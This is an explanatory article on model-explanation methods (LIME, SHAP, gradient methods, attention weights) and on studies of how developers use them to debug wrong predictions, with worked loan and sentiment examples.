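LIME replaces the complicated model with a simple one that is meant to hold only near the input in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, defined the explanation of an input x as the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g imitates the original model f near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of features. For the linear version that developers normally use,

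L = Σ πₓ(z) × [ f(z) − g(z′) ]², with πₓ(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

Here z is a made-up input, and z′ is a simplified copy of it with a 1 for each part of the original input that is present and a 0 for each part that is absent. D is a distance, and the width σ controls how quickly a made-up input's influence falls with distance from x.

For the loan applicant, LIME first makes up several thousand applicants with different incomes, debts and durations. It queries the bank's model for each one's risk and gives more weight to those closer to the real applicant. Then it fits a linear model to the weighted results and reports that model's coefficients as the explanation. The original model can be of any type, because LIME only needs its predictions. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples.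 Explaining one prediction by the Inception image network took about ten minutes.

For images, LIME greys out patches of similar neighbouring pixels instead of changing single pixels, and for text it removes words. This makes the result readable but limits what it can reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model calls a photograph "retro" because the whole picture is sepia-tinted, no selection of patches can explain that prediction.

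LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a weighted linear model to predictions for altered inputs. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME would return Shapley values if it used KernelSHAP's weights and dropped the penalty. LIME's own weights are a rule of thumb. In the loan example, a simplified version of LIME can be fitted to the eight averages, using each once. With the kernel width that the library would choose for three columns, about 1.3, the coefficients are −0.04 for income, +0.16 for debt and +0.33 for duration. The fitted model gives the applicant a risk of 0.67 instead of the predicted 0.70, because LIME doesn't require its contributions to add up to the prediction.

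Halving the kernel width changes LIME's coefficients to −0.01, +0.19 and +0.38. As the width shrinks further, they approach 0, +0.20 and +0.40, which are the changes from hiding one of the applicant's features at a time. A developer who wants to know what matters close to this applicant may prefer these figures to the Shapley values, but has to know that the width determines what LIME measures.

### Methods that use gradients

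KernelSHAP and LIME use only the model's inputs and outputs. Gradient methods use its internal calculations and are usually much faster, but they require the model to be differentiable, meaning that a tiny change in an input produces a smooth, measurable change in the output. Neural networks generally meet this requirement, but decision trees do not, because their predictions stay flat and then jump at a split. Developers who can reach a model only through a company's web service usually can't obtain gradients either.

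The plain gradient can miss an important feature. Suppose a neural network's risk score rises steadily with debt up to 20,000 and stays flat above that. For an applicant with a debt of 40,000, the gradient is zero, although debt has raised the score as far as it can. Integrated gradients avoids this because it adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the real input x:

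IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

If x′ has no debt, the whole rise happens in the first half of the path, and debt gets full credit. Like Shapley values, the contributions sum exactly to the difference from the reference. Many implementations set x′ to all zeros, which Sarpong and Commey list among the common choices. For an image, this is usually a black picture, so black pixels get no credit even where they matter. Variants of the method use paths other than the straight one.

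Grad-CAM needs access to the last convolutional layer of an image network. Each channel of that layer is a small grid showing where the network has detected some pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid, multiplies each grid by its average, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero. It then enlarges the result into a heatmap the size of the input image. The heatmap is coarse because the original grid may have only seven cells on each side.

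SmoothGrad adds random noise to an image many times and averages the resulting heatmaps. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) reports other researchers' result that a version of LIME for continuous data gives the same explanation as SmoothGrad, on average, if both use the same random noise. So a method that only perturbs a model's inputs can give the same explanation, on average, as one that reads its gradients.

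### What the default settings decide

A call to any of these tools with default settings relies on choices someone else made. The defaults below come from the documentation of the two Python libraries. The SHAP defaults are for version 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026.

| Choice | SHAP | LIME for tables |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison data | General call: at most 100 of the rows supplied. TreeSHAP without background data: training counts stored in the trees | Values drawn from the spread of the training data |
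| Samples per explanation | KernelSHAP: 2,048 + 2 × features | 5,000 |
| Features that get a score | KernelSHAP: 10 | 10 |
| Neighbourhood width | Not used | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Correlated features | KernelSHAP: ignores the correlation when it fills in missing values | Ignores the correlation when it makes up inputs |
| Random seed | KernelSHAP: none set | None set |

Each library sets its own defaults for these methods. For example, the R package kernelshap by default calculates exact values for up to eight features and uses 200 background rows.

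**Comparison data.** As with the bank's earlier formula, a different comparison can change the explanation completely. Suppose the developer of the bank's model uses a file of recent customers as background data, without noticing that all of them took loans as long as the applicant's. Replacing the applicant's loan duration with theirs changes nothing, so duration gets an attribution of zero. The average prediction for this group is 0.50, and it stays at 0.50 when the applicant's income is known. It rises to 0.70 when the applicant's debt is known, whether or not the income is also known.

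| Background data | Starting point | Income | Debt | Duration | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 0.30 | −0.05 | +0.15 | +0.30 | 0.70 |
| Customers with equally long loans | 0.50 | 0 | +0.20 | 0 | 0.70 |

Both rows are correct. The upper row shows why the model rates the applicant as riskier than the average customer, and the lower row shows why it rates the applicant as riskier than other people with long loans. But a developer who sees only the lower row could conclude that the model ignores loan duration, when duration is the main cause of this applicant's above-average risk rating.

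The limit of 100 rows is a smaller problem. SHAP's standard way of hiding features takes a sample of 100 rows if the developer supplies more, although SHAP's guidance for TreeSHAP is that 100 to 1,000 rows work well. If the model's predictions typically vary by 0.20 from customer to customer, an average over 100 customers is typically off by about 0.02. An error of that size hardly matters for duration's +0.30, but it does for income's −0.05. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) record that version 0.52.0 added a message telling developers when the library has reduced their data to a sample, but it is an informational message, which Python hides by default.

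Background data is optional in TreeSHAP. Without it, the library uses the training counts stored in the trees, as in the calculation with the two branches. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) notes that XGBoost has this version built in. It is also the most widely used version, according to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026), although it can give different explanations for two trees that make identical predictions, because the counts depend on how each tree arranges its splits.

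**Correlated features.** Real customers with large debts may also tend to take long loans. Overwriting one feature and leaving the others alone can then produce applicants who could not exist. If a table records the duration in both months and years, KernelSHAP will run the model on a loan that lasts 60 months and two years. No such row appeared in the training data, so the model's prediction may be arbitrary, but KernelSHAP still includes it in the average.

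The alternative, a conditional calculation, averages the predictions for real customers who share the applicant's known features instead of overwriting features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that this creates a different problem, which the duplicate column illustrates. Months and years contain the same information, so knowing either has the same effect as knowing both. With four features instead of three, the loan result becomes −0.03 for income, +0.17 for debt and +0.13 for each duration column. Debt now has the longest bar, and the two duration bars together come to 0.27 instead of 0.30, even though the bank's predictions have not changed.

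If the model uses only the months column, KernelSHAP avoids this result by giving the years column a score of zero and leaving the other scores unchanged. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two approaches a "catch-22", and the loan example supports them, because one approach relies on impossible applicants and the other lets a redundant column change the ranking. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional approach but assumed independent features in KernelSHAP to make the calculation practical, so its usual output differs from the definition whenever features are correlated. SHAP can also group correlated columns, but only if developers request it.

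Since version 0.47.0, released in March 2025, KernelSHAP has kept only the ten strongest features by default. In a model with sixty features, at least fifty get a score of zero, even if the model uses all of them. The remaining scores must still add up to the full difference between the prediction and the baseline, so they include credit that belongs to the omitted features. A developer who wonders whether five features would work as well as sixty could easily mistake those zeros for evidence that the other features are unnecessary. A team that upgraded the library in 2025 without changing its code may also have seen its charts change.

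**Units and classes.** With its standard settings, TreeSHAP explains an XGBoost classifier's output in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of default and the chance of repayment. A risk of 0.70 is 0.85 on that scale, so a bar of +0.30 does not mean 30 percentage points. To get a chart in probabilities, the developer has to change the output setting and supply background data. For a scikit-learn random forest, SHAP returns one set of contributions for "default" and another for "repay". The contributions in one set are the negatives of those in the other, so a developer who plots the wrong set sees every sign reversed. Côté and colleagues do not report what caused the wrong sign their interviewee saw. It could have been a mistake like this, unsuitable background data, or a real fault in the model.

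The default width of LIME's neighbourhood grows with the number of columns, from 1.3 for three columns to 5.8 for sixty, regardless of how sharply the model's behaviour changes near the applicant. By default, LIME also draws its made-up applicants from the training data as a whole, not from around the real applicant, and relies on the weights to keep the explanation local. If few of the 5,000 samples are close to the real applicant, they largely determine the result.

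*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that LIME's fitting involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The banking data scientist's experience fits this view better than Ribeiro and colleagues' expectation that the weights would make LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise". Fixing the random seed makes LIME return the same answer every time, but that answer still depends on the random samples that seed produces. Raising the number of samples, or running LIME with several seeds and comparing the results, is more informative.

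By default, LIME also sorts the values in each numerical column into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. Its chart for the loan applicant might therefore show a score for "debt above 12,000", which compares applicants in that bin with everyone else. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) describes a LIME weight as the effect of raising a feature by one unit while the others stay the same. That reading is wrong under the default setting, because an extra 1,000 of debt changes the simple model's output only if it moves the applicant into another bin.

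## Attention weights as a ready-made explanation

SHAP and LIME produce their scores by running a model repeatedly on altered inputs. Many neural networks already compute numbers that resemble these scores, called attention weights, during an ordinary prediction. Attention weights are never negative, add up to 1 and are easy to display as a heatmap over the words of a text. The developers who told Nguyen and colleagues that they used explanations relied on SHAP or on visualizations of attention weights.

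### How attention works

A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. An attention layer updates each vector with information from the others. To do this, it multiplies every vector by three learned matrices, which gives each token a query, a key and a value. One token's query and another's key determine how much information passes between them, and the value is the information that passes:

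Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax( QKᵀ / √d ) V

Q, K and V hold one query, key and value per token as rows, and d is the length of a key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Dividing by √d keeps long vectors from producing extreme scores. For each query, softmax turns the scores s into weights wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), and the layer uses these weights to average the values.

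Suppose a small sentiment model processes the review "The plot drags" and updates the vector for "drags", whose query is (2, 0, 1, 0). To keep the arithmetic short, each value is a single number, and the model uses the weighted sum of the values as its sentiment score. A negative score means a bad review.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
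| The | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | 0 | 0 |
| plot | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | +1 | +0.09 |
| drags | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | −4 | −0.98 |
| **Sum** | | | | **1** | | **−0.89** |

A real layer does this for every token at once, using several parallel copies called heads, each with its own matrices. It then joins the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix.

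### Why the weights attract developers

Developers can get attention weights directly from the model, without choosing background data, a number of samples or a neighbourhood width. In PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, a standard attention layer returns its weights along with its output unless the developer turns this off, according to the *MultiheadAttention* documentation. In transformers, Hugging Face's popular library of ready-made models, the developer sets `output_attentions=True` to get the weights for every layer, head and pair of tokens, as *Model outputs* describes.

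The weights are also easy to draw. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) shows the two usual displays. A heatmap colours a grid with one row for each query and one column for each key. A bipartite graph prints the text twice and joins the tokens with lines that reflect the weights. BertViz, an open-source tool, draws these lines for a chosen layer and head. Hugging Face's AttentionMaskVisualizer shows which tokens a model can attend to, not the weights it computes for them.

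Pictures of attention weights often look convincing, but they may not show what produced a model's answer. In an example from *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a question-answering model is given the sentence "John travelled to the garden" and assigns its largest weight to "garden", which makes it look as though that word produced the answer.

### What a heatmap leaves out

In the heatmap for "The plot drags", the brightest word would be "The", which adds nothing to the score because its value is zero. The only negative contribution comes from "drags", which has about a quarter of the weight. The heatmap shows the weight given to each value but not the value itself.

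Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token has anything useful to contribute. In trained transformers, much of the weight often goes to the first token or to punctuation, a pattern known as an attention sink. A developer who assumes the token with the highest weight is the most important may therefore investigate one that contributes little.

A model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer also produces 144 heatmaps for each text. PyTorch's attention layer averages the weights across heads by default, which can hide what each head does. If one head gives 0.9 to "drags" and 0.1 to "The", and another does the reverse, the average is 0.5 for both words.

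Finally, the labels on the heatmap become less accurate with every layer. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "drags" already contains information from "The" and "plot". When the next layer gives that position a large weight, it draws on this mixture, but the heatmap still labels the position "drags". *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* makes the general point that the input to an attention layer is not necessarily the input to the model.

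### The case against attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights behave as an explanation should. They mainly used recurrent networks, an older design that processes text in sequence. These networks read each text in both directions and had a single attention layer on top. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, recognising diagnoses in hospital records and answering questions.

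Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with gradients and with the change in the output after deleting each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes, and the correlation with deletion from 0.05 to 0.44. Both correlations were lowest for posts about hockey and baseball from 20Newsgroups. On nearly all the datasets, gradients and deletion agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with either.

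Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor deletion gives a word's true importance, and many irrelevant words can add noise to a rank correlation. But when they tested a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Noise alone would not explain that difference. They suspect that the recurrent network is harder to explain because it mixes information from all the words before the attention layer weights them. If they are right, transformers, which mix information in every layer, should have the same problem.

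Jain and Wallace also expected different weights to lead to a different prediction. One of their examples is a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", which the model scored 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative. The original heatmap highlighted "waste", but they found a very different set of weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same score. Randomly shuffling the original weights typically changed the output by only 0.006.

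They repeated this across the datasets, searching for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, they found weights that were almost as different from the originals as possible. The main exception was hospital records that the model identified as belonging to diabetic patients. A few words probably reveal the diagnosis in these records, and moving the weight off them changed the prediction.

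Such alternatives are easy to find. For "The plot drags", weights of 0, 0.622 and 0.378 also give a score of −0.89, but the heatmap is now dark on "The" and brightest on "plot".

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but criticized the experiment with alternative weights. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so the experiment could adjust 179 weights while preserving only one output. Jain and Wallace had also chosen new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would compute them. In the example, no one has shown that a model with sensible queries and keys would produce the weights 0, 0.622 and 0.378.

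Wiegreffe and Pinter ran their own tests on six of the same classification datasets. They first replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones and retrained the model, to see whether learned weights improved its performance. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records. They dropped the two news datasets, since weights that a model doesn't need can't explain much about it.

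They then trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to measure how much the attention weights varied as a result. The weights were fairly stable for short film-review sentences but varied a great deal for records of patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternatives for those records less remarkable. The variation is still a problem for developers, because retraining the model could change the heatmap for no useful reason.

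For a fairer version of the disputed experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to copy the original model's predictions while computing different weights. Their training objective for each text was

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where ŷ stands for a prediction and α for the weights, a marks the new model and b the original. TVD measures the difference between the predictions, KL the difference between the weights, and a larger λ puts more pressure on the weights to differ. These models did exist. On all four remaining datasets, one of them matched the original's F1 score with substantially different weights, although Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had exaggerated how far the weights could move.

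In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the alternative weights were as informative as the originals. They built a simple classifier that processes each word without its context and used weights from different sources to set how much each word counted. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short review sentences | Full film reviews |
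|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most on three datasets and practically tied on the fourth, which is evidence that they are not arbitrary and pick out words useful for the task. But a developer debugging a model needs to know whether it used those words for a particular prediction, and results from a classifier with a different design cannot show that.

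### Two meanings of "explanation"

The two papers disagree less about the results than about what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace think it has to be faithful, so a large weight should mean that the word was responsible for the prediction. If the weight can move from "waste" to "was" without changing the output, neither heatmap shows why the model classified the review as negative. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that an explanation may also be merely plausible, which means it makes sense to people but need not match the model's computation. A second heatmap doesn't refute such an explanation, and only people can judge how plausible it is. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that their own results should make researchers cautious when the aim is faithfulness.

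Developers looking for a fault need a faithful explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the dispute usually assumes that the user is a developer, and asks why anyone with this aim would choose attention over methods designed to score input words, such as integrated gradients or LIME. Those methods have the weaknesses already described, but they cover the whole path from input to output, while an attention weight describes only one step.

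Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, ran experiments with people on tasks where attention weights correlate well with feature importance. They concluded that even on these tasks, attention-based explanations were unsuitable for increasing people's trust in a model and reliance on it. This result matters more to a developer who wants to persuade customers than to one who is debugging a model.

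*Explainability for Large Language Models* predicted in 2023 that the debate was unlikely to end soon. Much of the research has since shifted to other approaches. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The largest group, 31%, dealt with concept-based explanations, which look for recognisable ideas in a model's internal representations. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the model's computation, accounted for 19%, and feature attribution and saliency maps for 18%.

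### Fast attention no longer stores the weights

The method has also become less convenient. The weights for a text form a grid whose size grows with the square of the text's length. For 100 tokens, the 144 heads of the model above produce 1.4 million weights. For 10,000 tokens they produce 14.4 billion, or about 29 gigabytes at two bytes each. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* (library documentation, version 5.12.0) explains that basic attention stores the full grid in memory, while faster versions rearrange the calculation to reduce memory traffic. FlashAttention, for example, processes the grid in small blocks and never stores all of it.

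The library's default is now PyTorch's fast function, `scaled_dot_product_attention`, which returns the output without the weights. To get the weights, a developer has to switch the model to the basic version, `eager`, which is slower and uses more memory. PyTorch's own attention layer still returns weights by default, but its documentation recommends turning them off for the best performance.

Developers can therefore still get the weights for a short text and a small model by changing one or two settings. This is harder with long texts. In *Retrieving Attention Weights from scaled_dot_product_attention*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, one user recomputed the weights by hand from the queries and keys, but another ran out of memory trying to do the same. Updates can also break the feature. *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned* repaired a fault in version 5 of transformers that kept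 developers from getting the attention weights of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. As with gradients, a company's web service usually doesn't provide the weights.

### When to change the input or the model instead

Attention weights can help developers check the attention layer itself, for example by revealing a faulty mask. A mask stops a model from drawing on certain tokens, such as the blank padding that brings short texts up to a common length. Hugging Face warns that a developer who writes a custom attention function without registering a matching mask can lose these restrictions without any error message. A heatmap with weight on the padding would expose the mistake immediately.

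The weights can also suggest where to look for a spurious cue. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that they can reveal a model concentrating on the wrong parts of its input, if someone knows which parts are right. If a topic classifier gives most of its weight to a punctuation mark, the mark may be a spurious cue or an attention sink. To find out, the developer has to delete or replace the mark and run the model again.

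If the developer removes "The" from the three-word example, its weight passes to the other words. "plot" rises to 0.269 and "drags" to 0.731, and the score falls from −0.89 to −2.66. "The" was therefore softening the rating by drawing weight away from "drags", although the heatmap suggested it was the main reason for the bad rating and its zero value suggested it was irrelevant.

To learn whether a particular head matters, the developer has to change the model, for example by switching the head off or making its attention weights equal, and run the test set again. If the errors stay the same, the head's heatmap is unlikely to explain them, though it may be that another head performs the same function.

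## Debugging one wrong prediction at a time

Per-example debugging is a series of guesses about how a model works, each tested by a change such as deleting a word or switching off an attention head. The developer chooses a wrong prediction, looks at its attribution, forms a hypothesis about the cause and tests it by changing the input or the data. If the hypothesis holds, the developer looks for similar errors, fixes the cause and tests the model again.

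### A loan recorded in days

The bank's model gave the loan applicant in the earlier example a 0.70 risk of default, but the applicant has since repaid the whole loan. That doesn't necessarily make the prediction wrong, since about three in ten applicants with that risk should repay. But the loan officer had considered this applicant safe, so the developer decides to investigate.

The SHAP chart gives +0.30 to duration, +0.15 to debt and −0.05 to income, so the developer checks the duration first and finds 720. Durations should be in months, but 720 months is sixty years, longer than the bank lends to anyone, so somebody may have entered the duration in days. The prediction did not look absurd, because the model's decision tree only tests whether the duration exceeds a certain length and so treats 720 like the duration of any other long loan.

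According to the contract, the loan ran for 720 days, or about 24 months. The developer changes the entry to 24 and runs the model again. The applicant now goes down the tree's other branch, the predicted risk falls to 0.10, and duration's contribution changes from +0.30 to −0.15.

The developer needs both the contract and the second run. The contract proves that the record was wrong, and the second run shows that the wrong unit was enough to cause the high score. The second run alone wouldn't prove the record was wrong, because a shorter duration would have lowered the predicted risk even for a customer who really had a long loan.

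The chart alone could not have identified the fault, because at least three different faults could produce the same +0.30:

| Fault | What happened | How the developer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Bad record | Somebody entered this applicant's duration in days | Compare the record with the contract |
| Bad training data | The applicant's loan really is long, but many "long" loans in the training data were short, risky loans recorded in days | Search the training data for impossible durations, correct them and retrain |
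| Bad model | All the records are right, but the tree has too few splits and treats five-year loans like ten-year ones | Train a deeper tree on the same data and compare the errors |

SHAP calculates the bar from the model and its input, regardless of how either came to be that way. The bar would also be the same if nothing were wrong and the applicant were simply one of the three in ten who repay.

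Next, the developer searches for other loans longer than 40 years. Suppose there are 200 recent ones, all from one branch whose software exports durations in days. The developer converts them to months and adds a check that rejects impossible values. Finally, the developer reruns the model on the 200 corrected applications and the ordinary test set, in case the change has broken something else.

A repair may not change a model's score on the standard test set. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026), researchers repaired a classifier of face photographs by training it further on corrected examples. Its accuracy on the standard test set stayed at 0.997, but its accuracy on images generated to lie close to the model's decision boundary rose from 0.935 to 1.000. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives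 one reason standard scores can mislead. The test data often contain the same spurious cues as the training data, so a model that relies on them still scores well.

The autonomous-vehicle developer told Nguyen and colleagues that training the same model on the same data several times can give different results. An error that disappears after retraining may therefore have disappeared by chance. Training both the old and new versions several times would help rule this out, but it multiplies the computing required.

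### How computer-vision developers look for faults

Developers often skip some of these steps. For *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners with at least three years' experience in industry or public organisations. The researchers described an image classifier, supposedly left behind by an intern, that would tell blind people what kind of room they were in. Participants saw its accuracy, a table of the rooms it confused and some sample photographs, and explained how they would decide whether it was ready for use. They could not run the model, so the study records what they said they would do.

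Participants mentioned almost no explanations other than saliency maps. Less experienced participants used the maps only to look for objects that the model relied on but shouldn't. Some participants doubted that this was practical, since a table, for example, can be in a kitchen or a dining room. Some more experienced participants used the general shape of the maps to judge whether a model had memorised its training images. One of them explained, "Saliency maps are really tiny: it over-trains." Some used the maps for a last check before release, and most used them to show clients or colleagues how a model worked. Another participant stopped looking at saliency maps once a model reached 99.9% accuracy.

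Most participants acted on a hypothesis without testing it first. They would change the data or the model, retrain and see whether the results improved. This is slow, and an improvement is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because new photographs can improve a model for reasons unrelated to the suspected fault. Only three described a quicker test. One, who imagined that the model might associate white with kitchens, would cover everything in a photograph that wasn't white and see whether the predicted probability of "kitchen" rose.

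A year earlier, in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) watched 18 practitioners debug a real model that recognised ten species of bird. The researchers had planted faults in it. In the training photographs, every gila woodpecker appeared with a cactus and no other bird did. The pine grosbeaks in the training data were red males, so the model tended to mistake the yellow females for American goldfinches. It also recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them, but this caused no errors because the test photographs showed water too.

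Each participant had an hour with an interface built for the study. It showed SmoothGrad heatmaps, short descriptions of what the heatmaps highlighted, and statistics on how often the model used each feature. The descriptions were based on crowdworkers' annotations. Participants usually started from a table of the species that the model confused. Clicking on a pair of species brought up four groups of photographs: for each species, those the model had classified correctly and those it had mistaken for the other species.

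Comparing the groups helped some participants find specific causes. The statistics showed that the model generally used red to recognise pine grosbeaks. It had classified one American goldfinch as a pine grosbeak because the brightness of the photograph made the bird look reddish. Finding this cause required looking at the photograph, since the statistics did not cover brightness.

Balayn and colleagues gave participants one point for a fault with a sensible correction and half a point for a well-described fault without one. Participants scored 3.5 on average, and some experienced ones reached 7. Five people suggested adding classes, for example to separate male grosbeaks from female ones. Three others with long experience in computer vision found fewer than two faults because they did not want to debug by examining the model's features. The researchers left these three out of their plots.

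The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show how much the explanations contributed to these scores. The researchers also steered participants towards four failures in each session. Without that prompting, participants seldom thought to look for faults behind correct predictions, such as the water around the mergansers.

Some participants misread the heatmaps by assuming that whatever the model used in its correct predictions was a good reason, and that whatever it used in its wrong predictions caused the error. But the model could identify a woodpecker correctly for a bad reason, as the cactus example shows. Only two participants asked how the interface computed the heatmaps, and none considered that some of the bright pixels might be noise.

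### Which faults attributions reveal

Two years after the randomisation test appeared, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to other faults. The researchers deliberately damaged image classifiers at different stages and checked whether 15 attribution methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, revealed the damage.

| Type of fault | What the researchers did | What the heatmaps revealed |
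|---|---|---|
| Data: spurious cue | Put every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest | Most methods gave much of the weight to the background |
| Data: wrong labels | Swapped the labels of 10% of the training images | Little: heatmaps looked similar with right and wrong labels |
| Model: lost weights | Replaced learned weights with random ones, starting at the output end | Guided backpropagation and several related methods barely changed |
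| Test time: unfamiliar input | Gave pictures of clothing to models trained on other kinds of images | Little to the eye: some heatmaps resembled those of a model trained on clothing |

The heatmaps were most clearly successful at exposing the spurious background. The damaged model could sort empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so the researchers knew it had learned the background. They compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the background, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a more lenient standard, but these scores are less impressive because the researchers had built that standard partly from attributions of the background.

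To test wrong labels, they compared two heatmaps of the same training image, one from a model trained with the right label and one from a model trained with the wrong label. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. A heatmap shows which parts of a photograph the model relies on, and a dog is in the same place whether it is labeled a dog or a bird. A developer who suspects bad labels therefore has little reason to start with a heatmap.

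For the unfamiliar clothing images, many of the heatmaps looked similar to those from a correctly trained model, but calculations showed that for most methods the two models' rankings of pixels by importance were almost unrelated. A developer who debugs by looking at heatmaps would probably miss this difference, and would seldom have a second, correctly trained model for comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and heatmaps from one of three gradient methods, then rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale. A model without faults received a median rating of 3 or 4, depending on the method. Models with mislabelled training data received 1 or 2, but the participants based these ratings overwhelmingly on the wrong breed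 names rather than the heatmaps. They rejected the model with lost weights and the one facing unfamiliar breeds for the same reason.

The model that relied on backgrounds received a median rating of 2 or 3. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps highlighted something unexpected, but some still recommended the model.

The study is only indirect evidence about debugging, because its participants stood in for users of a model and had to decide whether the model was defective. A developer with a wrong prediction already knows that something is wrong and needs to find the cause. The researchers add that people may rely more on heatmaps when they know too little about the subject to judge the predictions themselves.

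### Few tests compare debugging with and without explanations

*Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that would directly measure whether explanations help people find the causes of a model's mistakes. Researchers first agree on the causes of a set of mistakes, such as a hidden object or a lack of training examples. They then randomly assign participants to two groups, which see the same mistakes and predictions, but only one group sees explanations. The explanations have helped only if that group identifies the causes more often.

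Sarpong and Commey wrote in 2026 that evaluations with experts on real tasks remained rare. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) adds that researchers have hardly tested whether a more accurate explanation helps people understand a model better. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to the design that Davis and colleagues recommend, but none compares developers who have feature attributions with developers who don't.

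The closest study is *AgentStepper* (2026), which concerns software agents, programs that use a language model to carry out programming tasks in many steps. Its debugger lets a developer step through an agent's actions and read a one-sentence summary of each. Participants identified the bug in 6 of 10 cases with the debugger and 2 of 12 without it. These counts appear to combine two tasks per person, so the number of people was probably about half as large. The two groups were almost equal at understanding what an agent had done, with median scores of 67% and 64%. The result is encouraging for debugging tools, but it isn't evidence about whether a SHAP chart would help a developer.

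Two other experiments compared one kind of explanation with another, so neither shows that explanations are better than none. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people debugged agents that learn by trial and error. Those who could search for videos of particular behaviour did better than those who received a fixed selection. Six of the eight who could search revised their hypotheses after seeing the results, which suggests that they were testing their ideas rather than just looking for support. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) showed non-experts similar examples from the data to help them judge whether a prediction was right. They judged better when the selection of examples took important features into account.

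*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) provides the least encouraging evidence. It describes a large experiment on whether attribution maps helped people understand image classifiers. The maps were useful in some situations, but no method helped people understand the models' failures. The proposed reason is that a map shows which part of an image a model uses, but not which features of that part. With the bird classifier, for example, a bright patch on a grosbeak's breast doesn't show whether the model is using the colour, the texture or the shape. A developer would need to know that it was the colour to realise that yellow females were missing from the training data.

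This may also be why participants in the bird study used written descriptions and statistics as well as heatmaps. If so, the study's good results may have come more from combining these sources than from attribution alone.

### Why developers suspect the data

The developers Nguyen and colleagues interviewed said faults in the data were the most common cause of errors. Two of them checked the quality of the data before they looked at the model. This order suits people who use standard models. One developer said that a developer was unlikely to do better than an existing algorithm on an established problem. Developers working on autonomous driving commonly responded to a weakness by collecting more data.

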